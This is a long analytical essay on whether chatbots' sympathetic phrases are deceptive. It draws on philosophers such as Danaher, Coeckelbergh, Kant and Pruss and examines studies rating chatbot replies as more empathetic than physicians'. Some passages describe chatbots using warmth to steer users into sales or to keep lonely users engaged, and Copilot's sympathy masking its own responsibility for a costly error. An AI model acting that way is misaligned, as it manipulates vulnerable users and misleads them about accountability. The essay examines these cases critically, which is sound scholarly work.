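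The behaviour has to be consistent and complete, however, so a single sentence is not much evidence. Painted eyes on a robot should not convince anyone that it can see, and people should check whether its gaze follows them or whether it can describe their clothes. Similarly, judging "I'm sorry to hear that" would mean looking at what else the chatbot does. It probably does well while explaining the phone contract, since it will be patient and won't make jokes. It may do less well over time, because a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations will greet the user the next morning as if his father were alive. Danaher would call its concern incomplete or unsophisticated rather than false.

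Consistency is a bigger problem. If the user asks whether the chatbot is really sorry, it may well say that it has no feelings, as ChatGPT told Inzlicht and his co-authors. What a system says about itself is part of its behaviour, so on Danaher's own test this disclaimer counts against the condolence being sincere. The disclaimer can't be discounted just because it comes from training, since the condolence does too.

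Another, more general objection is that behaviour is better evidence of feeling in some cases than in others. If a friend sounds sorry, the most likely explanation is that she is, but if an actor sounds sorry on stage, the script explains it. A language model's training likewise explains its sympathetic phrases, whether or not the model feels anything. Danaher argues that facts about biology and brains should not override good behavioural evidence, but he does not address facts about why the behaviour occurs. He could answer that actors reveal they were acting when they leave the theatre. A chatbot has no offstage behaviour, so under his test a good enough performance would eventually count as real feeling, and many people will see that as a reason to reject the test.

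*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) summarises earlier work by Lim, who would judge authenticity by origins as well as appearances. A theme park castle with all the right towers is more convincingly authentic if skilled artisans built it with period methods. By analogy, an authentic condolence from a machine would have to arise through something like the process by which people come to feel sorry. This standard is stricter than Danaher's, but it does not rule out machines.

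Danaher still takes hidden state deception very seriously, and calls it betrayal when the robot has become something like a friend or carer to its user. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a man courts a woman through letters she believes come from someone else. Suppose the phone company's chatbot says how sorry it is about the user's father and then steers him into taking over the contract himself. Danaher would object to the concealed sales aim but not to the missing sorrow. A helpline is too impersonal for this to count as betrayal in his sense, but it probably would if a companion chatbot did the same after months of affectionate talk.

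### Three charges in one

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, a manuscript dating from 2011, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh defends emotional machines by dividing the accusation of deception into three claims: that such robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others.

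Coeckelbergh rejects the claim that robots intend to deceive, because he thinks intention requires consciousness, which robots lack. Designers do have intentions, but they usually want to make the robot easy to communicate with, not to fool people. He adds that some deliberate illusions are harmless, such as films for young children in which bears and rabbits talk. He seems right about most chatbots, but not about cases where a company scripts sympathetic phrases to make customers believe it feels sorrow.

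Coeckelbergh considers two things critics might mean when they say the emotions are unreal. They might mean that the emotions do not come from a living body. He grants this but asks why it should matter to someone who enjoys the exchange, given how readily people respond to artificial characters in films and games. Or they might mean that the emotions do not express an inner self, as real ones do. He doubts that even human emotions do this, since the ideal of emotional authenticity is a fairly recent product of Romanticism. Neither reply addresses the simplest meaning, which is that nothing is felt. A person can be sceptical about inner selves and still know whether he is sorry that his neighbour died. Films are also a poor comparison, because a film character never tells a child that it is sorry about her own grandfather. If chatbots have no feelings, as is usually assumed, this part of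 the charge holds for "I'm sorry to hear that" when the user takes it literally.

Coeckelbergh gives a more ambitious answer to the claim about pretence. He draws on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that studies things as they appear to us, to argue that nobody can sharply separate what a robot is from how it appears. It can be a machine in the laboratory and a companion at home, and neither appearance has priority. Few critics will accept that, but chatbots can be defended against the charge of pretence without it, because how much a chatbot pretends depends on what it says. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) assigns chatbots that claim humanlikeness, agency and selfhood to its Level 3, and those that correct the user and are open about their human-like design to Level 1. By this measure, a chatbot with a woman's name and photograph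 that says "My heart breaks for you" pretends much more than one that says "I'm sorry to hear that" and readily tells users it is a program.

Coeckelbergh suggests that people may one day stop asking whether an emotional response is authentic and ask only whether it is appropriate. A condolence after a death would easily count as appropriate. He also thinks critics risk being paternalistic when they tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. But people still care about what lies behind an expression of feeling, so he advises designers who want people's trust to build robots that do not seem deceptive.

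### When people say it without feeling it

People also say "I'm sorry to hear that" without feeling sorry, and in some jobs they do it many times a day. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings as part of paid work. Larson and Yao (2005) apply the idea to doctors in *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in the Patient-Physician Relationship*, and distinguish deep acting from surface acting. According to the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005), a doctor who is deep acting uses imagination and emotional memories to bring about a real feeling for the patient, while one who is surface acting shows an emotion she does not have. Larson and Yao urge doctors to practise both consciously, though Larson says in HealthDay's *And the Oscar Goes to . . . Doc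 Brown?* that deep acting is preferable.

Doctors have good reasons to express empathy they don't feel. KevinMD's *Can you fake empathy until it becomes real* (2015) describes a physician who has to give a patient bad news after a night awake with a sick child. According to the University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, and at least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout. Medical schools also teach the outward signs of empathy. *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work* (Vinson and Underman, 2025) lists greeting patients, sitting beside them, making eye contact and touching a shoulder to comfort them, and attributes the trend partly to consumerism and corporate medicine. A call-centre clerk reading condolences from a screen has even less opportunity to feel anything.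 If none of these people wrongs anybody, it is hard to see why a chatbot would by using the same words.

One reply is that the doctor, unlike the chatbot, could have felt sorry, which makes the doctor's words better evidence of feeling. Some doctors who say "I'm sorry" are sorry, so a patient who takes the phrase at face value will often be right, whereas a chatbot user who does the same will always be wrong if, as is usually assumed, chatbots cannot feel sorry.

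Insincere sympathy is worse from a person than from a chatbot in one respect. Because people can feel sorry, patients have reason to believe a doctor who says so, and an insincere doctor abuses that trust. A user who knows that chatbots feel nothing has no such trust to abuse. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* notes that showing fake emotion can count as manipulative among humans, though much depends on why the person does it.

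A person's words may also have something other than feeling behind them. A tired doctor who says "I'm sorry" through surface acting may be making an effort for the patient's sake, and she remains answerable for how she treats him. In the terms used earlier, she may at that moment have motivational empathy without affective empathy. The Hastings Center Report article *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* goes further and argues that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, and that an encounter with a chatbot lacks it. A doctor who feels nothing that morning still recognises the patient as a person, and the patient can recognise her as one.

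The clerk is a closer match. He may not care about the caller, and he will not remember her name tomorrow. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that genuine empathy is a sign of future closeness and commitment. When a sister says "I'm so sorry", the listener can expect her to come to the funeral, but callers know not to expect anything like that from a clerk. If his phrase is acceptable because both sides expect so little from it, a chatbot's can be acceptable for the same reason when it is helping someone cancel a phone contract. The comparison is much weaker when a chatbot takes the place of a nurse or a friend.

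### Placebos, secret and open

Mark Thornton attributes the quality of chatbots' consolation to their averaging of many people's words, but doubts that its quality settles whether people should use it. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he compares such consolation to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better, and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI. *People Now Rate AI Empathy Higher Than Human Empathy*, a Mindful AI newsletter summarising his argument, explains the comparison through a consensus in medical ethics that doctors should not lie to patients to produce a placebo's benefits, even though the relief is real.

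The analogy counts against "I'm sorry to hear that" only if the user's comfort depends on believing that someone is sorry. Inzlicht and his co-authors insist on transparency, so they would not defend comfort that depended on that belief. They therefore disagree with Thornton more about whether the benefits require deception than about whether benefits excuse it.

Doctors can test whether placebos work without deception by telling patients that they are getting one. *Are Open-Label Placebos Ethical?* (Blease, Colloca and Kaptchuk, 2016) identifies the idea that placebos require deception as a key premise of the ethical debate, and trials of openly given placebos have put that idea in doubt. Big Think describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 127 patients with chronic back pain to either their usual treatment or an honestly labelled placebo. Over three weeks, the placebo group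 reported less pain. The comparison group knew it was getting nothing new, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention or from patients' wish to please the researchers. Still, the result suggests that a placebo can relieve pain even when patients know what it is. By analogy, a user might find some comfort in "I'm a program and don't have feelings, but I'm sorry to hear that."

In an older, less reassuring trial, doctors told patients with neurosis that sugar pills had helped many people with their kind of condition and might help them too. Many said they got better, and Big Think reports that these patients then decided the pills must have been real drugs. The doctors had told them the truth, but their improvement persuaded them otherwise. Someone who feels better after a night of talking to a chatbot could reason the same way and conclude that something in it must care about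 him, despite the notice at the top of the screen.

In *Open-Label Placebos Are Deceptive and Should Not Be Used in Clinical Practice*, Tresker and Louhiala reject even openly given placebos. The back-pain trial can't settle whether such placebos are deceptive, because patients who know a pill is inert may still be misled about what it can do for them. Chatbots raise a similar worry when a single disclaimer accompanies hundreds of messages of warm concern. What users believe in that situation matters more than whether the company has published the disclaimer.

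The analogy is imperfect in two ways, one in the chatbot's favour and one against it. A sugar pill contains nothing that acts on back pain, whereas a chatbot's reply may contain something useful. If the bereaved user reads that poor sleep is common after a death, this can reassure him because it is true, whatever he believes about the chatbot's feelings. But a patient with back pain mainly wants less pain, which an openly given placebo may provide. A bereaved man may want somebody's actual concern, as Nozick's thought experiment suggests, and a chatbot cannot provide that by being honest.

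### If the user knows

The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks that a chatbot's honesty would not make its sympathy acceptable, even when the user feels better. In *AI and emotion* (2026), he imagines a pill that produces the warm glow people get from doing something selfless. He thinks it would be wrong to take the pill without having done the good deed, even for someone who knows he hasn't, because the feeling is too morally important to counterfeit. More generally, he holds that people should not deliberately induce morally important emotions, in themselves or in others, that do not fit the facts.

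Feeling that another person wishes you well, or that you are not alone, is fitting only when a person really is behaving towards you in the relevant way, and Pruss holds that a chatbot is not a person. He thinks there is a plausible case that companies tune chatbots, through user feedback and the instructions they write for them, to make users feel that someone cares about their concerns. If so, he considers the tuning wrong even though "any sensible user knows that the chatbot has no cares". He says he turned down paid work reviewing the reasoning of Anthropic's models because of such concerns.

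Pruss allows for unintended side effects. He sometimes feels grateful when an AI gives him a good answer, and he thinks it can be acceptable to keep using it if the benefits are large enough compared with that side effect. He doubts that companies can say the effect is unintended, because leaked instructions to chatbots mention emotional cadence. Those instructions show that companies care how a chatbot sounds, but not necessarily that they want users to feel it cares about them. A company might ask for a gentle tone simply because a brisk answer to a message about a death would be unkind.

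If Pruss is right, the transparency that Inzlicht and his co-authors require does not remove the wrong, and openly given placebos do not show how to remove it. But under Pruss's principle, only some of the comfort a chatbot gives is wrong. "That must be very hard" may leave a user whose father has died feeling that his grief is reasonable. This feeling fits the facts, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. The principle applies more naturally to a feeling that the chatbot itself is sorry for him.

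Pruss's argument also seems to condemn some things that few people think wrong. A parent gives a frightened child a teddy bear so that he will not feel alone. The bear is not really company, so the child's feeling does not fit the situation, and the parent produces it on purpose. Pruss has a possible reply in his discussion of theatre. He distinguishes disapproving of a real person from disapproving of what someone does in an imagined situation, and suggests that theatre audiences have, or should have, only the second kind of response. The child may likewise be imagining company. But a bereaved man typing to a chatbot may also be imagining that someone is sorry for him, and Pruss's argument would then apply to him only if his feeling were no longer a response to something he was imagining.

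## The view that the phrases are politeness or make-believe, not claims

When a chatbot says "I'm sorry to hear that", it may not be presenting itself as feeling anything. The phrase may be a polite formula, like "Dear Sir" in a letter, or a character's line in a game the user is playing. It may also be empty, because a chatbot is not the kind of thing that can offer condolences. Most critics and defenders of such phrases assume that they do present the chatbot as feeling something, and disagree about whether this matters.

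### Politeness and common knowledge

A taxpayer who begins a letter to an inspector with "Dear Sir" isn't claiming to be fond of him. The phrase only marks the start of the letter and shows that the writer knows the custom. An inspector who felt flattered, or a colleague who called the taxpayer a liar, would have misunderstood the convention.

Immanuel Kant thought much of good manners was harmless for a similar reason. *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved* (Gregory, 2022) discusses an appendix to *The Metaphysics of Morals* in which Kant describes courtesy, hospitality and gentleness as tokens that create a beautiful illusion of virtue. Kant adds that the illusion is "not deceptive since everyone knows how it must be taken". A host who tells every guest he is delighted to see them deceives no one if they all know he says it out of courtesy.

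In his *Anthropology*, Kant distinguishes illusion from deception by whether the impression remains after people learn the truth. He calls it deception when a visitor mistakes a statue in lifelike colours for a living person, because the impression vanishes as soon as she realises what it is. He calls it illusion when the figures in a clever painting still seem to walk about even though she knows they are paint. Kant thinks civilised people are actors who put on affection, modesty and respect for one another, and he counts their performance among the permissible illusions.

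The same test applies to a chatbot's condolence. If the bereaved user reminds himself that nothing in the program is sorry about his father, and the opening still seems kinder than starting with a list of documents, it is an illusion in Kant's sense. If it now seems worthless or insulting, it was a deception. Perry's point that people respond well to sympathetic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them would make those messages deceptions, like the statue. But a reader who assumed a human wrote the message probably loses more on learning the truth than someone who opened the chatbot himself.

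Kant's permission also depends on what manners are for. He thinks that people who love the appearance of goodness gradually come to love goodness itself, and that courtesy obliges others to be courteous in return. A chatbot does not grow kinder by writing kind words, although its user might. Kant also values sociable illusions because they counter tempting excuses, such as an idle person's belief that there is nothing wrong with staying comfortable. His appendix on manners opens with a duty not to isolate oneself. This argument does not support a company that uses warm phrases to keep a lonely man typing when he might otherwise have gone out to see someone.

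The defence works only for phrases that everyone knows how to interpret. Nobody asks whether a letter writer means "Dear Sir". As Austin noticed, it makes sense to ask this of someone who says "I'm sorry", even if the question is rude. People also strengthen "I'm sorry", which would be pointless if it were only a way of starting. Nobody writes "Truly dear Sir", but "I'm so sorry to hear that" is common, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I'm really sorry to hear that" in an exchange that Magnus and colleagues report.

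How well the politeness view fits also depends on the occasion. When a parcel is late, "I'm sorry to hear that" is nearly as much a formality as "Dear Sir" in a letter. Magnus and colleagues use the term "rote apology" for messages like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold, and say that music would do almost as well. They allow that rote apologies may have some value as rituals of politeness, but think one may insult a person who has suffered serious harm. The same seems true of condolences. A bereaved man who takes the phrase as a formality is not misled, but he gets little or no comfort from it.

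"My heart breaks for you" is much harder to defend as a formula than "I'm sorry for your loss." The second is a standard thing to say after a death, so a writer who chooses a stronger phrase gives the reader reason to think he has stronger feelings to express. Similarly, a tax inspector would be puzzled by a letter that began "Dearest Sir" instead of the usual "Dear Sir."

Language models weaken the defence even for milder phrases, because they rarely use only stock expressions. As Magnus and colleagues point out, they write words that suit the occasion rather than play back a fixed message when something has gone wrong. A chatbot might open with "I'm so sorry about your father, and that you're having to deal with a phone company in the same week." No convention covers that sentence. It looks as if somebody thought of it for this user, which probably makes it more consoling. As chatbots get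 better at condolence, it becomes harder for their makers to argue that everyone knows the words are a formality.

Kant's "everyone" refers to a community with shared habits. Letter writers had generations to learn how literally to take "Dear Sir", but people have only recently begun to receive condolences from chatbots. Only surveys and experiments can show how people interpret those condolences.

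### Playing along with a character

The phrases can also be defended as make-believe, even if they are not polite formulas. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1990 that people engage with fiction much as children play pretend, using props. In an example from Magnus and colleagues, a child playing firefighter climbs onto the living-room couch, which is a fire truck in the game. The couch is the prop, and the fire truck is part of what the players imagine. On the view known as chatbot-fictionalism, a chatbot's text is also a prop, and the user imagines somebody who wrote it. So when the chatbot writes "My heart breaks for you", somebody's heart is breaking in the game, but nobody has claimed that this is true outside it.

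In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a make-believe. Widely accepted theories imply that the output means nothing, because the system has no intention to communicate and does not follow linguistic conventions. Yet people learn things from chatbots, and it is sometimes more reasonable to trust one than to trust a person. Mallory's account lets him explain this without crediting machines with abilities they lack or calling their users deluded.

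Some users describe themselves as pretending. In 2026, Voinea, Register and colleagues collected published remarks by several of them. A woman who had set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, though his effects on her life were. Another compared her chatbot partner to romance novels, which people read knowing they are untrue. Someone who used a chatbot that imitated a dead man "just wanted to pretend it was really him". The remarks show a chatbot can move people who hold no false beliefs about it. They are weak evidence about users in general, because they come from people who agreed to talk about their chatbots and had some reason not to sound foolish.

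According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, the philosopher Tom Roberts observes that people grow fond of chatbots yet have few qualms about wiping their memories or switching them off, and do not worry that they are bored between conversations. One would expect people to treat a fictional character this way, but one would also expect the same behavior from people who had never thought about the matter. Magnus and colleagues suspect that most users have given little thought to what a chatbot's apologies amount to. Users who have neither believed nor imagined that anyone is sorry are not engaging in make-believe.

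The man with the phone contract is a difficult case for the same reason. On Walton's theory, as Voinea and colleagues explain it, a person takes part in a game of make-believe only if he considers himself subject to its rules. Someone who sets up a chatbot as a boyfriend has clearly done this, but the bereaved man only asked about a contract. A fictionalist could reply that people often join in without noticing. For example, someone who tells a friend to look up from Orion's belt is using a fiction about a Greek hunter to point at stars, and would readily admit, if asked, that there is no hunter.

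Magnus and colleagues think this example shows why make-believe suits information better than apologies, since the speaker cares about the stars and not about the hunter. A user who treats "The company will need a death certificate" as an assertion can learn something about the company, but one who pretends that a chatbot has apologised only ends up with more pretence about the chatbot. By this reasoning, pretending that a chatbot is sorry about a death teaches the user nothing either. Sympathetic phrases can sometimes be informative, though. A patient who pastes in a test result she does not understand and gets a reply beginning "I'm so sorry" learns that the result is bad, whether or not anyone is sorry, provided that the chatbot keeps the phrase for bad news.

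Most people want comfort from a condolence, however, and a game can give comfort without teaching anybody anything. A more serious problem for the fictionalist is that the user's father is a real person. Magnus and colleagues imagine a figure in a computer game who apologises for stealing from the player's character, and then one who apologises for forgetting the player's actual birthday. The theft took place in the fiction, but the birthday is real, so the player has to pretend that the figure has some attitude towards him personally. A condolence for a real death is like the birthday apology. The user would also have to read "I'm sorry about your father" as pretence and "send them a copy of the death certificate" as fact, although both are in the same reply and nothing on the screen marks the change.

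### Fiction that leaks

A user who really is playing along may still come to harm. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that fictionalism helps to explain how people interact with chatbots, but argue that it does not resolve the ethical concerns. The concerns they mention include emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion, and only delusion plainly requires a false belief. For example, a woman who knows that her chatbot companion is fictional may still spend more than she can afford to go on talking to it. Fictionalism might show that nobody misled her, but someone may still have wronged her.

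Voinea and colleagues are fictionalists, but they still hold companies responsible for harm. They call chatbots "leaky" fiction because their design weakens the barrier between the fiction and the user's life. A novel has chapters and a last page, and a video game has loading screens, but a chatbot is available at any hour, often remembers what the user told it, and appears in a window much like the one where friends' messages arrive. A message such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on the user's sense of what friends owe each other. Voinea and colleagues also list simulated empathy among the features that may draw users further into the fiction of a real, caring partner.

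Under a negligence standard, people are responsible for a harm if a prudent person could have foreseen it and acted to prevent it. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel whose hero kills himself and which people later linked to real suicides. Once the book was out, however, he could not change readers' copies or control how they read them. AI companies have less control over each conversation than Goethe had over his novel, since users write half of it, but the companies can monitor what happens and change the system afterwards. Replika's makers, for example, reduced its capacity for erotic role-play after noticing that their chatbots were sexually harassing users. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even when they could not have predicted a particular reply.

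Because this argument is about harm, it gives little reason to blame a phone company whose chatbot offers one condolence before explaining a contract. It also implies that fictionalism is not true for every user. Voinea and colleagues think most users can probably keep the fiction separate from their lives, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles are more likely to confuse the two. Users who do confuse them no longer take "My heart breaks for you" as make-believe.

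Other users let a chatbot's phrases win them over, though they are neither playing nor simply confused. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who has been chatting for days with an AI girlfriend. He knows she is a bot, but he lets himself be persuaded by her declarations of adoration because they make him feel less lonely and more attractive. Kaczmarek calls this self-deception, and thinks it goes against a prima facie duty, one that other considerations can outweigh, to try not to be wrong about ourselves and the world. She thinks people who neglect the duty in this harmless way very rarely deserve condemnation. Someone may be right to tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, yet not be entitled to say so to another lonely person whom the simulation makes happy.

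Kaczmarek thinks ordinary assistants are deceptive only in a weak sense, because they simulate empathy to make communication smoother. Like Danaher, she would rather reserve the word "deceptive" for technology that clearly violates social norms. She has no doubt that it applies to a chatbot girlfriend that simulates emotions to sell the premium version of an app.

Self-deception makes it hard to tell who is playing. When asked, the player and the self-deceiver will both say that it is only a program, so the admission that works for Orion proves little here. Their behavior after the conversation reveals more. A child who pretends the couch is a fire engine does not expect it to drive him to school. But a man who stops answering his friends because he feels the chatbot understands him is relying on the game for something real, whatever he says when asked. Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of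 Warsaw's science news service, notes that researchers still need to find out how far people in deep emotional relationships with AI deceive themselves and how far they knowingly engage with fiction.

### Empty words

Magnus and colleagues call a chatbot's apologies "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements that people make without caring whether they are true. They admit that the definition does not quite fit, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. They consider widening it to cover indifference to whether the act of apologising succeeds. Their more important argument is that a chatbot lacks the agency an apology requires.

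A condolence asks less of the speaker. Magnus and colleagues work with a list, by the philosopher Nick Smith, of twelve features typical of the weightiest apologies. Five of these have no place in a condolence:

- accepting responsibility for the wrong
- having the standing to accept blame
- naming the moral principles that make the harm wrong
- sharing those principles with the victim
- committing oneself to reform and redress

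Much of the case against chatbot apologies therefore does not apply to expressions of sympathy. Magnus and colleagues stress that people who accept an apology treat the other party as accountable and able to keep a commitment. Even a chatbot that does better next time has not had a change of heart. But a bereaved man who answers a condolence with "thank you" is not forgiving anyone or relying on a promise. Magnus and colleagues also object that chatbots apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, justified or not. People rarely check the facts before offering sympathy, and it would be strange if they did. Even so, indiscriminate sympathy can do harm, as when a man complains that his former girlfriend has ignored forty messages and the chatbot says it is sorry to hear that.

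The rest of Smith's list is less favourable to chatbots. A condolence should acknowledge the loss and reach the bereaved person, and a chatbot's condolence does both. It should also convey regret, come from a sincere intention and be accompanied by fitting emotions such as sorrow, but chatbots are usually assumed to have no regret, sincere intentions or emotions. A condolence without any feeling or concern is little more than good manners. A lack of feeling may matter less in an apology, because a company that coldly admits its mistake, pays compensation and changes its practice has done much of what an apology is for.

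Another of their arguments concerns the first person and applies to both acts. Someone who hears a friend say "I am angry" concludes that the friend is angry, and does not come to think "I am angry". A chatbot writes "I" because people wrote "I" in its training text, and Magnus and colleagues argue that echoing other people's words this way cannot give it beliefs about itself. If so, the "I" in "I'm sorry to hear that" refers to nobody. The argument does not apply to a message such as "All of us at the company are sorry for your loss", which refers to actual people, who may be sincere or insincere.

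Frankfurt's definition of bullshit fits sympathetic phrases better than it fits apologies, because "My heart breaks for you" describes the speaker more plainly than "I'm sorry," which does so only in part. Training leads a model to write such phrases whether or not it feels any sorrow. This comes close to speaking without regard for the truth, though a system that cannot care about anything may not count as indifferent.

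Sympathy can also take the place of an apology that the user is owed. When a user complained that an earlier wrong answer from Copilot had cost them $130, Copilot replied, "I'm really sorry to hear that". A bystander might say the same about a loss someone else had caused, although Copilot then added that it wanted to help make things right. Such a reply could mislead even a user who knows that chatbots feel nothing, because it obscures who is responsible.

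Sympathetic phrases can mislead people even if the words are empty. Similarly, a shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote loses money because the note is worthless. Magnus and colleagues observe that even people who would call a chatbot's apology empty on reflection may not experience it that way during a conversation. They therefore treat its emptiness as a reason for designers to be careful.

### When the phrase would mislead nobody

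If the phrase is a convention, it misleads nobody as long as the user knows the convention and expects no more from a chatbot that uses it than from a call-centre clerk. The setting has to encourage this expectation. A phone company's chatbot does so if it writes one plain "I'm sorry to hear that" and moves on to the contract. Replika's website discourages it by advertising the product as "the AI companion who cares". The defence doesn't cover "My heart breaks for you" in either setting. Where it does hold, the user should not expect much comfort from the phrase.

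Make-believe can allow both the stronger phrase and the comfort, but it requires more of the user. He must enter the game knowingly, or at least be able to recognise it as a game, and he must not let it decide matters outside it, such as whether to ring his sister. The company has to help him by keeping the fiction visible. Character.AI tells users in the box where they type that everything its characters say is made up. That is a start, but people easily stop noticing a line that is always there. A company that used the character's affection to keep him from leaving would undermine the condition its own defence depends on.

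If a chatbot's sympathetic phrases are empty, they are harmless when the user notices that nobody means them, as callers do when a bank's recording apologises for the wait. This is harder to notice with a chatbot than with a recording, because a chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written.

A general-purpose chatbot meets these conditions less reliably than a help desk or a role-playing app. People use the same chat window to ask about a phone contract, a recipe or a funeral. Someone writing about a funeral is no longer in the position of a customer with a clerk, and he may never have agreed to any make-believe. If the chatbot writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds unbearable", he may take it as real sympathy. Whether it misleads him depends on what he believes about the chatbot.

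## What was measured when chatbots were rated more empathetic than physicians

The best-known evidence that readers find chatbots empathetic comes from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), in which health professionals compared the answers that physicians and ChatGPT gave to the same questions. The professionals usually preferred ChatGPT's answers and rated them much more empathetic. Most similar studies since then have had similar results. All of them measured perceived empathy, nearly always as rated by people reading replies to somebody else.

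### The Reddit study

Ayers and colleagues took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question there, and moderators check the credentials of the health professionals who volunteer answers. The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had replied. On 22 and 23 December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the answer. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

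Five licensed health professionals acted as judges, with three assigned to each question. They read the question and both answers, which appeared in random order. The researchers had removed anything that revealed who wrote an answer, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each judge said which answer was better, then scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The judges preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, three for each of 195 exchanges.

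| | Physicians | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Replies scoring 3 or more for empathy | 19.5% | 85.1% |
| Replies scoring 4 or more for empathy | 4.6% | 45.1% |

On the empathy scale, 4 meant "empathetic" and 5 "very empathetic". Ayers and colleagues reported that replies scoring at least 4 were 9.8 times as common from the chatbot (45.1%, or 88 replies) as from the physicians (4.6%, or 9 replies). The ratio is so large partly because so few of the physicians' replies scored that high, and five more would have reduced it to about 6. It also depends on the cutoff. Replies scoring at least 3, "moderately empathetic", were only 4.4 times as common from the chatbot. The average scores are less dramatic but more informative. They put the typical physician's reply just above "slightly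 empathetic" and the typical chatbot reply between "moderately empathetic" and "empathetic".

Some of the chatbot's replies contained sympathetic phrases. One user had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number of a poison helpline. The chatbot began, "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye", then explained how long to rinse it and when to see a doctor. The judges gave the physician 2.33 for empathy and the chatbot 4.67.

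The opening phrase may not explain that score, because the chatbot also got 4.67 for an answer that expressed no sympathy. That answer, to someone who had hit their head on a metal bar, explained concussion, listed the warning signs and advised rest. A long answer about pain and bleeding near the tailbone also expressed no sympathy, and it got only 2.00. These examples are too few to show what the judges were responding to, but the question they answered combined empathy with bedside manner, and explaining something patiently can count as good bedside manner without any words of sympathy.

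### Long replies and hurried ones

The chatbot wrote four times as many words as the physicians, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have mistaken length for empathy. They therefore analyzed the physicians' longer replies separately. The judges preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of all evaluations, 71.4% of those where the physician's reply was above the median length, and 62.0% of those where it was in the longest quarter. The replies in the longest quarter also scored higher for empathy and quality than the physicians' other replies, but lower than the chatbot's.

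This check does not compare replies of equal length. The longest quarter of physicians' replies started at only about 62 words, whereas three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. Most of the physicians' "long" replies were therefore probably much shorter than the chatbot's. The preference for the chatbot shrank as physicians wrote more, and it might have shrunk further, or vanished, if they had written as much as the chatbot.

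Later studies suggest that length accounts for some of the gap but not all of it. One study in a review by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, had ChatGPT write full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Overall, medical students rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic than those of surgeons and other staff, but the brief answers alone did not differ significantly from the staff's. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain that matched the texts for length. In it, 84 clinical psychology students read three transcripts from real therapy sessions and three generated by a customised ChatGPT. When they did not know the source, they rated the generated transcripts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual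 correctness. However, the experiment used only six transcripts, and transcribing the real sessions removed the therapist's voice and face, whereas the chatbot's words were text from the start.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, re-examined 65 of the 195 pairs of Reddit replies to find out how the wording differed. Eleven research assistants who did not know who had written each reply rated the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings or expressions of concern, more reassurance, more signs of attention to what the patient had written and more encouragement to follow up. The largest difference was that the physicians' replies seemed more hurried, averaging 2.42 against the chatbot's 1.11. Measured in standard deviations, that difference was more than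 twice as large as the one for validation and concern.

The physicians were probably in a hurry. They were unpaid volunteers answering strangers, with no medical records and no duty to follow up. Ruben and colleagues warn that such replies are unlikely to represent how doctors write to their own patients, and say the value of their study does not lie in showing that the physicians were inadequate. Nobody had asked the physicians to be comforting. A doctor who tells a worried stranger in two sentences that he will be fine has helped him, even if the reply is rated low for empathy.

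### Judging replies to somebody else

The judges in the Reddit study were health professionals who were also its coauthors, which Ayers and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. They presumably knew that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and because the answers differed so much in length, they may often have guessed which one. The people who posted the questions did not rate the replies, and they had already read the physician's answer but never saw ChatGPT's.

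Patients might also have meant something different by empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which laypeople defined a clinician's empathy more by the quality of the relationship, while physicians gave more weight to what they themselves felt. To get closer to the patient's view, the researchers had 1,454 laypeople each read one question and one reply while imagining that they had asked the question. These readers also rated the chatbot's replies higher, 3.25 against 2.60 on a five-point scale, but the gap of 0.65 was less than half the 1.5 in the original study. The researchers also told every reader that the reply came from a physician or from a chatbot, which was false for about half of them. The chatbot's replies were rated higher under either label, though the label also affected the ratings.

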